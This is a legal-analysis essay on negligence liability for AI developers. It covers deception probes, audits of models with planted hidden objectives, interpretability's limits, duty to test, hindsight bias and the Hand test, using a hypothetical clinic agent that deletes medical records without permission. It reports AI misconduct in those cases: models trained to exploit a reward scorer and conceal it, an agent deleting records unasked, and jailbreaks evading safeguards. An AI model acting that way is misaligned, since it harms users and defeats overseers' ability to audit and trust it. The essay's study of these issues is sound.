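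Researchers cannot properly check a detector of strategic deception without clear examples of it, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field currently lacks them. Researchers often instead ask a model to play a deceptive character, but it is unclear whether a model that follows this instruction is deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and notes that developers present some of them as deception probes although they are in effect trained to detect lies. Researchers created one training set by telling a model to be honest or deceptive and then asking it where various cities are. A probe trained on such answers may be of little use for detecting an agent's misleading report about deleted files.

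Natarajan and colleagues also use the word "intent", writing that the instructions used to train their probes capture deceptive "intent" rather than patterns specific to a topic. They mean that the probes respond to something common to deceptive answers on different subjects. A lawyer could easily quote the researchers' wording to a jury as though it described a state of mind.

Jurors are likely to make this mistake even without a lawyer's encouragement. Rane argues that people are good at inferring what other people intend, and that this skill misleads them when they deal with a system trained to sound human. A chart that labels the feature with an everyday word would make the mistake more likely. The expert could reduce the risk by referring to the feature by number and showing jurors several other passages that activate it. If those include spy novels and news reports about fraud, the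 feature may represent the topic of deception.

Jurors might also overestimate what a model's intent would prove. Negligence does not require intent to harm. In California, the model's intent could not support punitive damages either, because a model is not one of the company's officers, directors or managing agents. A feature's label could still matter if one of those people had seen it. Suppose the head of product read a memo before release saying that a "deception" feature was often active when the agent described its own work. Even if the label was inaccurate, the memo would be evidence that a senior manager had reason to doubt the agent's reports.

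### Searches for planted behaviour

Researchers can test whether an audit can uncover a hidden problem by planting one and asking others to look for it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams found the objective, but the team without access to the training data failed.

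This suggests that a developer is better placed than outsiders to discover such a problem, because it has the training data. A plaintiff could use the study to argue that a developer should have found a hidden tendency in its own model. The study is weaker evidence that interpretability tools would have been the way to find it. Marks later noted that semantic search, which looks for documents by meaning, had been a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in this exercise. An engineer can run such a search on training data without examining the model's activations.

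*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, compares the tools directly. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, each time submitting ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right.

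The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, working entirely from outside the model by having a second AI write varied openings for the model to continue. Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Steering the model's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall.

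A developer accused of neglecting interpretability could cite these results to show that it reasonably focused on other tests. They would also make it harder for a developer to rely on a clean interpretability audit as proof that its model was safe. Tools also differ in what they find. With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them.

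A reasonable developer's success rate could be higher or lower than the investigator's. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working within a fixed limit, and a developer could spend far more time and money. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who gave a company ten suspicions about every model would be wrong about most of them, and each would take work to check. Success also depended heavily on how the problem arose. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours that the researchers had planted using written descriptions and then concealed with the weaker method, but it did much worse on models that had learned from example conversations.

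### Explanations that failed checks

Convincing explanations have misled interpretability researchers before. Early image classifiers were explained with saliency maps, which highlighted the pixels that seemed to have most influenced a decision. A map for "bird" would highlight the bird, which suggested that the classifier had learned something like a person's idea of a bird. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for these maps. As Rane recounts, untrained models produced similar highlights, although they had learned nothing about birds. A sensible-looking map was therefore poor evidence of what a trained model had learned.

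Sparse autoencoders have had similar problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. In a second set of checks, autoencoders with some of their parts set at random performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. Real models may differ from the artificial test, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. An expert who relies on a feature should at least show that a random one would not have worked equally well.

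In 2025, Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from its own research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the detector's training data. They expected probes that used only a few autoencoder features to be less easily misled by coincidences in the data than ordinary probes, but the ordinary probes did better. Other teams had also had poor results, and the company's researchers decided to give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

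The autoencoders did help the team find misleading patterns in its training data, though the researchers thought they could have found these in other ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) similarly reports that autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting poor data, but that simpler methods achieved similar results.

Marks disputes part of DeepMind's interpretation. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not have produced better detectors of harmful requests, so the experiment was not a fair test of whether autoencoders break activations down correctly. He also thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful already. His objection is scientifically reasonable, but a court would be more interested in whether the method could have revealed this particular danger. On that question, a failed practical test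 counts for more than an argument about what the method might achieve.

DeepMind's results could help either side in a lawsuit. A developer could cite them to show that a careful company had good reason not to rely on sparse autoencoders. A plaintiff could cite the same researchers' conclusion that ordinary probes took little compute, performed well and had many practical uses in monitoring for unsafe behaviour. That conclusion is fairly good evidence that probes for harmful requests were practicable for a model released in 2026.

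A different weakness of circuit explanations is that several can fit the same model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search of small networks for every explanation that met strict causal criteria. Researchers found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly and, for any one circuit, several valid accounts of what it was computing. Some of these explanations were incompatible, and the criteria gave no reason to prefer one over another.

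It is uncertain how far this applies to large models, where researchers cannot search exhaustively. If it does, two honest experts could give the clinic's jury different explanations, one saying that the agent chose the folder because it was large and the other because it was old. The disagreement might not matter for foreseeability, because both experts would describe an agent that deletes records without permission and would differ only about the manner of the harm. But it would matter if the family claimed that a particular safeguard, such as a rule against deleting old files, would have prevented the loss.

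### From detecting an error to correcting it

A plaintiff might argue that if a model's activations contained the right answer, the developer could have made the model give it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two small language models descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom a panel of doctors had judged to have an urgent problem. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, recognised 65 of the 144 (45%) in its written answers. A probe trained on its activations separated urgent cases from the others with an AUC of 0.982.

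The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but that figure compares two different measures, AUC and the proportion of urgent cases detected. A fairer comparison would set the probe to the same false-alarm rate as the model, and the gap would probably still be large.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those were urgent. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those were urgent. A classifier that distinguished invented cases from real messages, without using any medical knowledge, would have an AUC of about 0.83 for predicting urgency on the combined set. Some of the probe's success may come from differences in style between the two groups, and an opposing expert would ask about this.

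The researchers then tried to correct the errors by changing the models' activations. In the other model, Steerling-8B, adjusting medical concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Adjusting randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 of the missed emergencies, so the apparent improvement had little to do with the medical concepts. In Qwen, a sparse autoencoder produced 3,695 features associated with urgent cases, but adjusting the top 20 changed no outcomes. The researchers had trained this autoencoder on only the 400 cases, so it may have been poor. The most successful method pushed Qwen's activations strongly in a direction associated with correct answers. It corrected 19 of 79 missed emergencies and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

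On this evidence, a developer could fairly say that it had no reliable way to correct such errors from inside the model. That would not defeat the plaintiff's argument, because a probe can be useful without changing the model. For example, a nurse could read any message that received a high score. Whether a reasonable company would have added such an alarm depends on its cost and how often it would be wrong.

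### Whether a court has to open the black box

Rane calls interpretability research the "building blocks of responsibility". She argues that courts should focus on what developers knew and should have known about their systems, and that technical research increasingly helps to answer both questions. She accepts that interpretability is far from fully explaining how models behave. She recommends examining each model for each use the developer anticipates, and compares the results to nutrition labels, which differ between brands of the same food.

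Rane's proposal is strongest as an account of what developers could investigate. A study of one agent handling medical records is better evidence of what its developer could have foreseen than a general theory of language models. However, the *AuditBench* results suggest that looking inside a model is often not the best way to discover how it behaves. Her approach allows for this, because she wants developers to study behaviour as well as internal computations.

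In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence about a model's internal workings should not be the decisive test of whether someone should use it. They accept that such evidence is relevant, and think it may be the most direct sign of a hidden deceptive objective, but they would consider it alongside behavioural tests, independent review and the views of experts and affected people. Society lets surgeons operate on the basis of exams, supervised practice and monitoring, without a theory of how their brains reach decisions.

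Konrad and colleagues discuss whether to approve an AI system for a particular use, not whether a company was negligent, but their reasoning applies fairly well to negligence too. A jury deciding whether the clinic's developer was careless would want to know how it tested the agent, what customers had reported and whether it monitored the agent after release. An explanation of the model's computations could add to that evidence but could not replace it. Konrad and colleagues also cite the 53-point gap to argue that understanding a model does not bring control over it, but that figure is less reliable than they imply.

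Ramakrishnan sees no reason why judges should need to explain a model's inner workings to decide cases about AI, since they have never needed neuroscience to decide cases about human error. In a suit over a badly designed car, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell the car and the car's overall fatality rate. In a suit against an employer for careless supervision, they look at how it trained its staff and how often accidents happened.

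The defendant in a negligence case is the developer, so jurors can judge whether the people who tested and released the model acted reasonably on the information they had, even if nobody can say why the agent chose that folder. This answers a possible objection, that jurors do not understand AI models the way they understand other people. Rane notes that people share a biology and many basic experiences, which helps them predict one another.

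Causation is harder to prove. If the company was careless in failing to test, the family must show that testing would have prevented the death, perhaps by leading the company to delay the release or add a safeguard. Gabriel Weil argues that this link is difficult to prove because AI models are opaque, and he favours strict liability partly for that reason.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on causation when strict proof would defeat a class of deserving plaintiffs. If a company fails to give a warning, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. A federal appeals court went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Under that rule, the clinic's family might not need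 to trace the deletion through the model.

If a court insisted on stricter proof, interpretability could provide only part of it. Interpretability findings might show why the agent deleted the records, but not what managers would have done with a bad test result. Emails about earlier delays and fixes would be better evidence of that. Even to explain the agent's behavior, an expert can often run an easier experiment than intervening on its activations. If the developer blames the clinic's wording, the family's expert can run the same agent a few hundred times with different instructions and count how often it deletes the records.

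## When the developer did not test

Suppose the developer of the clinic's agent never tested whether it would delete files without permission. The dead patient's family obtains the company's records, but they contain no warning because nobody ran the test. Without proof of notice, the family has to rely on constructive knowledge and argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test and learned of the danger. This argument matters more for AI than for most products if Rane is right that people are poor at predicting what a model will do. She thinks the foreseeability of a harm therefore depends largely on how diligently the developer studied its model.

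### The manufacturer's duty to test

A well-known statement of the duty to test comes from *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (Wisdom, 1973), an asbestos case. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969 and breathed in asbestos dust throughout. He developed asbestosis and a form of cancer, and died before the trial. No manufacturer had ever tested how its products affected the workers who used them. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against six of the manufacturers.

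Judge Wisdom held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with scientific discoveries, and courts presume they know about them. They must also test their products, with an amount of research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and may not wait for others to report dangers. Borel won on strict liability for failure to warn, but Wisdom wrote that the foreseeability requirement for such claims matches the standard of care in negligence. The jury had also found four of the six companies negligent.

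Asbestos research shows why an expert can't trust every reassuring study. In 1945, researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In a 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers, almost half showed signs of asbestosis. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by relying on an outside test that lasted an hour when its customers will leave the agent running for days.

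New Jersey's Supreme Court took a similar approach to prescription drugs in *Feldman v Lederle*, a suit by a woman whose teeth had turned grey because of an antibiotic she took as a child. The court held that drug manufacturers must warn of dangers they should have known about from reasonably obtainable information.

The duty to test has limits. In a separate opinion in *Chapman Chemical Co. v. Taylor*, a case about weedkiller dust, one judge would have required only the tests "reasonably necessary in the circumstances". He thought that if the dust injured only one species of narrow-leaved plant, and the company had experimented on thousands of others, it would be wrong to hold the company liable for not testing that one. AI developers need this limit even more, because a general-purpose model has more possible uses than anyone could test.

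### Which tests were reasonable at the time

The family therefore has to name a particular test and show that a reasonable developer would have run it before releasing the agent in April. That requires some earlier sign of the danger. In *Bichler v. Eli Lilly*, Joyce Bichler had developed cancer at 17 because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant in 1953. No manufacturer had tested the drug's effect on the fetus. According to Judge Meyer's 1982 opinion for New York's highest court, Lilly conceded that by 1947 it knew DES might cause cancer in the user, could cross the placenta and had caused malformations in the offspring of mice. The company argued that it still could not have foreseen cancer in the user's child. The jury disagreed, and the court upheld the verdict.

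For the clinic's agent, the earlier signs could be complaints about a previous model or research on other companies' agents. Published methods and rivals' practice then help show which test the developer should have used. Suppose researchers published a test for unauthorised deletions in January, with free code, and two rivals reported their results on it in February. As an expert, the developer should have known about the test, and the rivals' results show that it was feasible. The family's argument would be weaker if one specialist team had described the test in March and nobody else had tried it. A test invented in May would not help the family.

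The developer can use the same kind of evidence to show that no suitable test existed. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court said that evidence about the state of the art is relevant whenever liability depends on what a manufacturer could have known. It would also help the developer if no rival had run the test, but that would not be a complete defence. The companies in *Borel* lost even though none of them had tested.

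A developer's own plans may be the best guide to what it should have done. Ramakrishnan cites several suits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a teenager's suicide. The Raine complaint alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch to May 13, 2024, to beat a Google release by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, using state-of-the-art tests concerning users' mental health, and that GPT-4o passed. If a schedule from early 2024 lists tests that OpenAI later dropped, it will find it hard to argue that no reasonable developer would have thought of them.

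### Running the test after the accident

In *Bichler*, experts had to testify about what an experiment on mice would have shown 25 years earlier. The clinic's family may be able to offer stronger evidence, because their expert can run the missing test on the original model if someone has kept a copy.

The expert would need the version the clinic used, along with its instructions, tools and settings. The expert would then run it on simulated office tasks and count the unauthorised deletions. Suppose the agent deletes something it shouldn't in 100 of 100,000 tasks, or 0.1%. The developer would probably have run a much smaller test. A test of 3,000 tasks would have had about a 95% chance of revealing at least one such deletion, compared with only 39% for a test of 500. The family would therefore argue that a careful developer would have run the larger test, and could cite Wisdom's rule that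 testing must be proportionate to the danger.

The developer may have deleted the version involved in the accident after replacing it, perhaps under the same product name. If the developer published that version for download, other people will probably have copies. Otherwise the expert might have to test a later version, which could be safer because the developer fixed the problem after the accident, or more dangerous because it can do more. The expert would have to explain why the differences don't matter, and often won't be able to.

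Testing methods also improve, so the expert should use only methods that existed before the release, and should spend no more on them than a reasonable company would have at the time.

Hindsight is a less obvious problem, because the expert knows what happened. Suppose a reasonable test in April would have covered 300 kinds of office task, with ten examples of each. Suppose also that the agent deletes important records only when asked to free up space, and does so in 2% of those cases. The test's ten examples of that request would have had about an 18% chance of revealing the problem. An expert who knows about the accident can run the same request 1,000 times and expect about 20 deletions. Those deletions show that the agent was dangerous, but not that a reasonable test in April would probably have revealed the danger.

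The family could reduce this bias by hiring testers who know nothing about the accident. The testers would receive the preserved model, a description of the product and the methods available in April. If eight of ten independent teams reported unauthorised deletions, the family would have good evidence that a reasonable search would have found them. Such testers would be hard to find after a famous accident, since most qualified people would have read about it.

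### Hindsight bias

Jurors also know that the accident happened. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias can make a precaution that seemed optional before the accident look essential afterward.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured this effect with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each student heard a recorded hearing or trial about a drawbridge in Duluth. An operator who watched the bridge in winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

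Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood, and 6 of the 25 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 29 of the 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn them against hindsight and ask them to consider how events might have turned out differently. Of the students who heard this warning, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

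The students decided without discussing the case as a jury would, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. Still, other researchers have found similar effects. The Jury Expert describes an experiment by Hastie and colleagues (1999) about a railroad that kept running despite an order to stop. Only 33% of participants judging beforehand thought it should stop, but 67% of those who knew that a train had crashed and spilled toxins called the company negligent. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which professional judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case also considered the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

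*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, points out that an accident can also be legitimate evidence of the earlier risk. Suppose the developer says that the agent destroys important records once in a million tasks. If the agent had performed only 1,000 tasks in total before destroying the clinic's records, the chance of such a loss under that estimate was about 0.1%, so the estimate is probably too low. But if 1,000 clinics had each given it 1,000 tasks, the same estimate implies a 63% chance that at least one clinic would lose records. Jurors who hear only about the unlucky clinic can't tell these situations apart.

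### Whether testing would have prevented the death

Even if the jurors find the developer was careless not to test, the family must prove that testing would have prevented the death. They must show that a test would have revealed the deletions, that the company would have responded by delaying the release or adding a safeguard, and that this response would have saved the allergy records. If each step is 80% likely once the previous one has happened, the overall chance is about 51%, barely enough for the family to win, and if each is 75% likely, the chance falls to 42% and the family loses. Few jurors will do this arithmetic, but the developer's lawyers only have to cast doubt on one of the steps.

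The first step is especially hard when the test is unreliable. In the California Court of Appeal's *Simmons v. West Covina Medical Clinic* (1989), a mother said she had lost the chance to discover a genetic defect in her unborn child because the defendants had not told her about a blood test. For the purposes of their motion, the defendants conceded negligence but argued that they had not caused the harm, because the test had only a 20% chance of detecting the defect. That argument is hard to answer when the plaintiff has to prove that causation is more than 50% likely.

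California law raises a further obstacle, because a failure to test may not support a negligence claim on its own. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (Reardon, 1999), Mildred Valentine had received silicone breast implants in 1975 and later learned that she had lupus, an autoimmune disease. Nine of twelve jurors found the manufacturer negligent in testing or inspecting the implants, but only eight found that this had caused her injury, one fewer than she needed. The California Court of Appeal held that the claim would have failed anyway, because the manufacturer had already defeated the claims over design, manufacture and warnings, and a failure to test cannot injure anyone by itself. The court refused to recognise a separate duty of long-term testing when the causal link was "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done".

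In California, the clinic's family should present the missing test as part of a broader claim, for example that the developer carelessly released an agent that could delete records without asking. They could also distinguish *Valentine* on its facts. Nobody could learn afterward what a long-term implant study would have shown by 1975, but an expert may be able to run the missing AI test in a few days and learn its result. Valentine also had little reason to think that more testing would have helped her, because by her second trial more than 30 controlled studies had found no significant link between implants and diseases like hers.

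Gabriel Weil objects that opaque models make causation hard to prove, and this objection applies directly when a developer did not run a test. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he lists the need for "provable negligence" as one of two main shortcomings of current law.

Opacity is a smaller problem here than Weil suggests, because an expert can run the missing test without understanding how the model works internally. Even if the model were transparent, we couldn't be certain how the company's managers would have responded to the result.

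### How far courts might relax the proof

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax proof of causation, and bases this partly on the heeding presumption. Courts that apply it assume the injured person would have followed the missing warning, which lets the plaintiff reach the jury on fairly weak evidence.

Some of Ramakrishnan's other examples are closer to a developer's failure to test. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor disappeared overboard and the captain decided against a search. Over five hours had passed since anyone saw the sailor, so a search might well have failed, but a federal appeals court made the defendant pay full damages. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. The California Supreme Court required the hotel to disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would also have witnessed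 what happened.

The heeding presumption applies best to the question of how the developer would have responded to a test result. Just as courts assume that people follow warnings, they could assume that a developer would have acted on a serious result. To rebut this, the developer would have to tell the jury that it would have released the agent even if it had known that the agent deleted medical records.

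Without such a rule, a company could benefit from its own recklessness. Managers who had already overruled their testers could argue that one more bad result would not have stopped the launch. A better question is whether the results would have kept a prudent manufacturer from selling the product. According to Justice Kupferman's opinion in the first appeal, the judge in *Bichler* asked the jury that question about selling DES for use in pregnancy. The jury answered yes, after hearing evidence that tests on mice would have revealed the danger within six months. But *Bichler* is limited support for adopting the question elsewhere, because Lilly never objected to it.

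The presumption is poorly suited to the question of whether the test would have found the danger. People usually heed serious warnings, but tests often miss problems, as the *AuditBench* investigator did even with its best tool. If courts presumed that any skipped test would have found the danger, the developer could be liable for almost any accident that followed. That would be close to the strict liability that Ramakrishnan's argument is meant to avoid.

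When the original model survives, a court has little reason to presume what the test would have shown, because the family's expert can run it. The case for shifting the burden is much stronger if the developer has deleted the only copy, because the developer's own conduct would then have left the family without evidence, as the defendant's did in *Haft*. The strength of the rest of the case may also matter. Ramakrishnan cites the Restatement's observation that many courts are lenient about causation when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear and the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence they reasonably could. A family can expect more leniency if the developer skipped a test that all its rivals ran than if the family relies on a method from a single recent paper.

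An experiment can also help with the last step, which is determining whether the company's response would have saved the records. The expert could give the preserved agent a rule that it must ask before deleting anything, then repeat the clinic's request. If the agent stops and asks about the allergy records, the remaining question is whether the clinic's staff would have said no.

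## From knowledge of a risk to breach of duty

Suppose the developer of the clinic's agent did test it before release. The agent deleted data without permission in three of 3,000 simulated tasks, which implied about 1,000 unauthorised deletions a day once customers were using it. The dead patient's family can now prove foreseeability fairly easily, but that doesn't make the developer negligent. Car companies know that some people will die in their cars, and selling cars isn't negligent for that reason alone. The family also has to show that the developer failed to take a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken.

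### The Hand test

The best-known test for whether a precaution was worth taking comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted some mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

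Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. He concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours because the wartime harbour was so busy.

Juries rarely hear this formula. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is still a useful guide to what the lawyers will argue about.

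Suppose each unauthorised deletion costs a customer $50 on average, mostly in staff time. At 1,000 deletions a day, the expected loss is $50,000 a day. The developer could make the agent ask for confirmation during every task. This would cost one cent on each of a million daily tasks, or $10,000 a day, and prevent 80% of the loss. Under Hand's test, the developer would be careless not to spend $10,000 to save its customers $40,000.

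Suppose the test overstated the real rate tenfold, perhaps because the simulated tasks were unusually confusing. The confirmation step would then save only $4,000 a day but still cost $10,000, so leaving it out would be reasonable. The table shows two other changes that would reverse the answer again.

| Assumption | Loss prevented per day | Cost per day | Careless to omit the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
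| 1,000 deletions a day | $40,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 100 deletions a day | $4,000 | $10,000 | No |
| 100 deletions a day, and one deletion in 100,000 kills someone | $12,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 100 deletions a day, and the agent asks only before deleting | $4,000 | $500 | Yes |

The third row values a death at $10 million, which adds an average of $100 to the cost of each deletion. A developer that counted only the staff time spent restoring files would miss most of the expected harm. The fourth row assumes that one task in 20 involves a deletion. The family's lawyers should therefore look for the cheapest precaution that would have worked, because the developer will prefer to discuss an expensive one.

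With the original confirmation step and no deaths, the break-even point is 250 deletions a day. If that had been the true rate, a test of 3,000 tasks would have produced three or more deletions only about 4% of the time, so bad luck in the test is a weak excuse. A difference between the test and ordinary use is more plausible, but the developer needs to have had some reason to believe in it at release. If its managers accepted the figure of 1,000 deletions a day and did nothing, learning a year later that the real figure was 100 won't help them much.

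### Evidence about each part of the calculation

Test results and logs of ordinary use are evidence of the probability of harm. Transcripts and customer complaints are evidence of its severity, because they show whether the agent tends to delete temporary files or medical records. The burden of a precaution is often the hardest part to document. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which engineers ran the same agent with and without the confirmation step. It might show that the step cut deletions from ten to two in 10,000 tasks, and that 3% of tasks went unfinished because users did not answer the agent's question.

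That second figure matters because a safeguard's main drawback is often lost performance. In the hospital case, where a criminal uses a model to disable a network, a filter that blocks hacking requests would also block some requests from people who defend hospitals. A developer that measured this loss before release can justify a weaker filter much more convincingly than one whose expert estimates it for trial.

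Hand's test is also harder to apply to the hospital case because a capability test doesn't measure the chance that a criminal will attack. Even if a model breaks into a simulated network every time, jurors can't calculate P from that result. They would have to estimate it roughly from how much the attack cost, how many people could attempt it and how often similar attacks had happened.

### Industry custom

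A jury can also compare a developer with its competitors. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If four of the clinic developer's five competitors made their agents ask before deleting, the family could argue that the precaution was well known and affordable.

Courts give a defendant's compliance with industry custom less weight than a departure from it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand, who also wrote this opinion, held the tugs' owners liable because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that "a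 whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

The decision is a warning to AI developers. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and all of them are under pressure to release quickly, so a practice they share may reflect that pressure more than any judgment about safety. But Hand could point to a radio that anyone could buy. The equivalent for the clinic's family would be a confirmation step that engineers had already shown to work.

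### Technical standards

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish agreed practices, some of which now cover AI. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small sample of reported decisions to see how courts use such standards. They found that compliance almost never settled a case in the defendant's favour, and noncompliance was rarely enough for the plaintiff to win. This is compatible with van der Merwe and colleagues' view, since evidence can be strong without being conclusive.

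A standard's value as evidence depended largely on whether it addressed the defendant and the risk in question, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. A cybersecurity standard, or one published after the agent's release, would be of little use to the family in the clinic example. Courts also worried that jurors might mistake a standard for the law.

Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI standards have arrived unusually early. In older industries, standards typically followed years of accidents and engineering experience. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to use AI standards mainly to support expert testimony and show which precautions were feasible, rather than as a safe harbour for developers that comply. The European Union's AI Act gives standards a stronger role, because a company that follows the officially adopted ones is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements.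 That presumption does not decide whether the company was negligent.

### A developer's own safety framework

Suppose the clinic developer had promised in its published framework to add a confirmation step to any agent whose rate of unauthorised deletions exceeded 0.05%. The test found a rate of 0.1%, but the company released the agent without the step. The family could use the company's own threshold to show that its staff had considered the precaution feasible and worthwhile before anyone was hurt.

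US courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard of care. A company might hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires, and judges don't want to punish it for that. The developer could also show that it had a good reason to depart from its safety framework, such as a better safeguard that its engineers had found.

A framework may not address the danger that injured the plaintiff. Most frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and may not mention deleted files or suicidal users. Breaking a promise to test a model for weapons risks would show that a company was willing to skip precautions, but it would be weak evidence that the company should have protected the clinic's records.

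### Three state laws

Three states have passed laws that turn some of these voluntary practices into duties for large developers of the most advanced models. The New York and Illinois details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
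| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus an annual independent audit |

None of these laws gives an injured person an easy new route to compensation. Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. Employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting certain dangers, but the act gives accident victims no new claim. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue either. A victim could sue under the Illinois act only if the act stated a right to sue or a court inferred one. Illinois courts infer one only when victims would otherwise lack an adequate remedy, and most people physically injured by an AI system can already sue for negligence.

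A violation could still help prove an ordinary negligence claim. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, many courts treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself if the violation harms someone the statute was meant to protect and the harm is the kind it was meant to prevent. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption. New York treats the violation as negligence in itself when the statute imposes a specific duty, while Illinois treats it as evidence for the jury to weigh.

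The clinic's family would struggle to use SB 53 this way. The act requires a framework for catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One patient's death from a missing allergy record meets neither threshold. The hospital family might do better if the attack endangered dozens of patients. But the act's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and the developer would say that the criminal was directing it. The act also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer can fall outside it.

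Causation is another obstacle. Failing to publish a document rarely injures anyone, and a late incident report cannot have caused the incident it describes. A plaintiff would probably benefit most from showing that the developer failed to follow its published framework. If the developer had promised to add a safeguard before release and did not, and the safeguard would have stopped the attack, the violation is closely connected to the injury.

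A developer that obeys all three laws can still be negligent. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. These laws mostly require disclosure, so a company could comply by accurately describing precautions that a jury would consider inadequate. The laws may affect negligence cases most through the dated public records they produce.

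### *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how both sides can rely on the same testing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They say OpenAI rushed the model's safety evaluation into a week, and OpenAI says the model passed.

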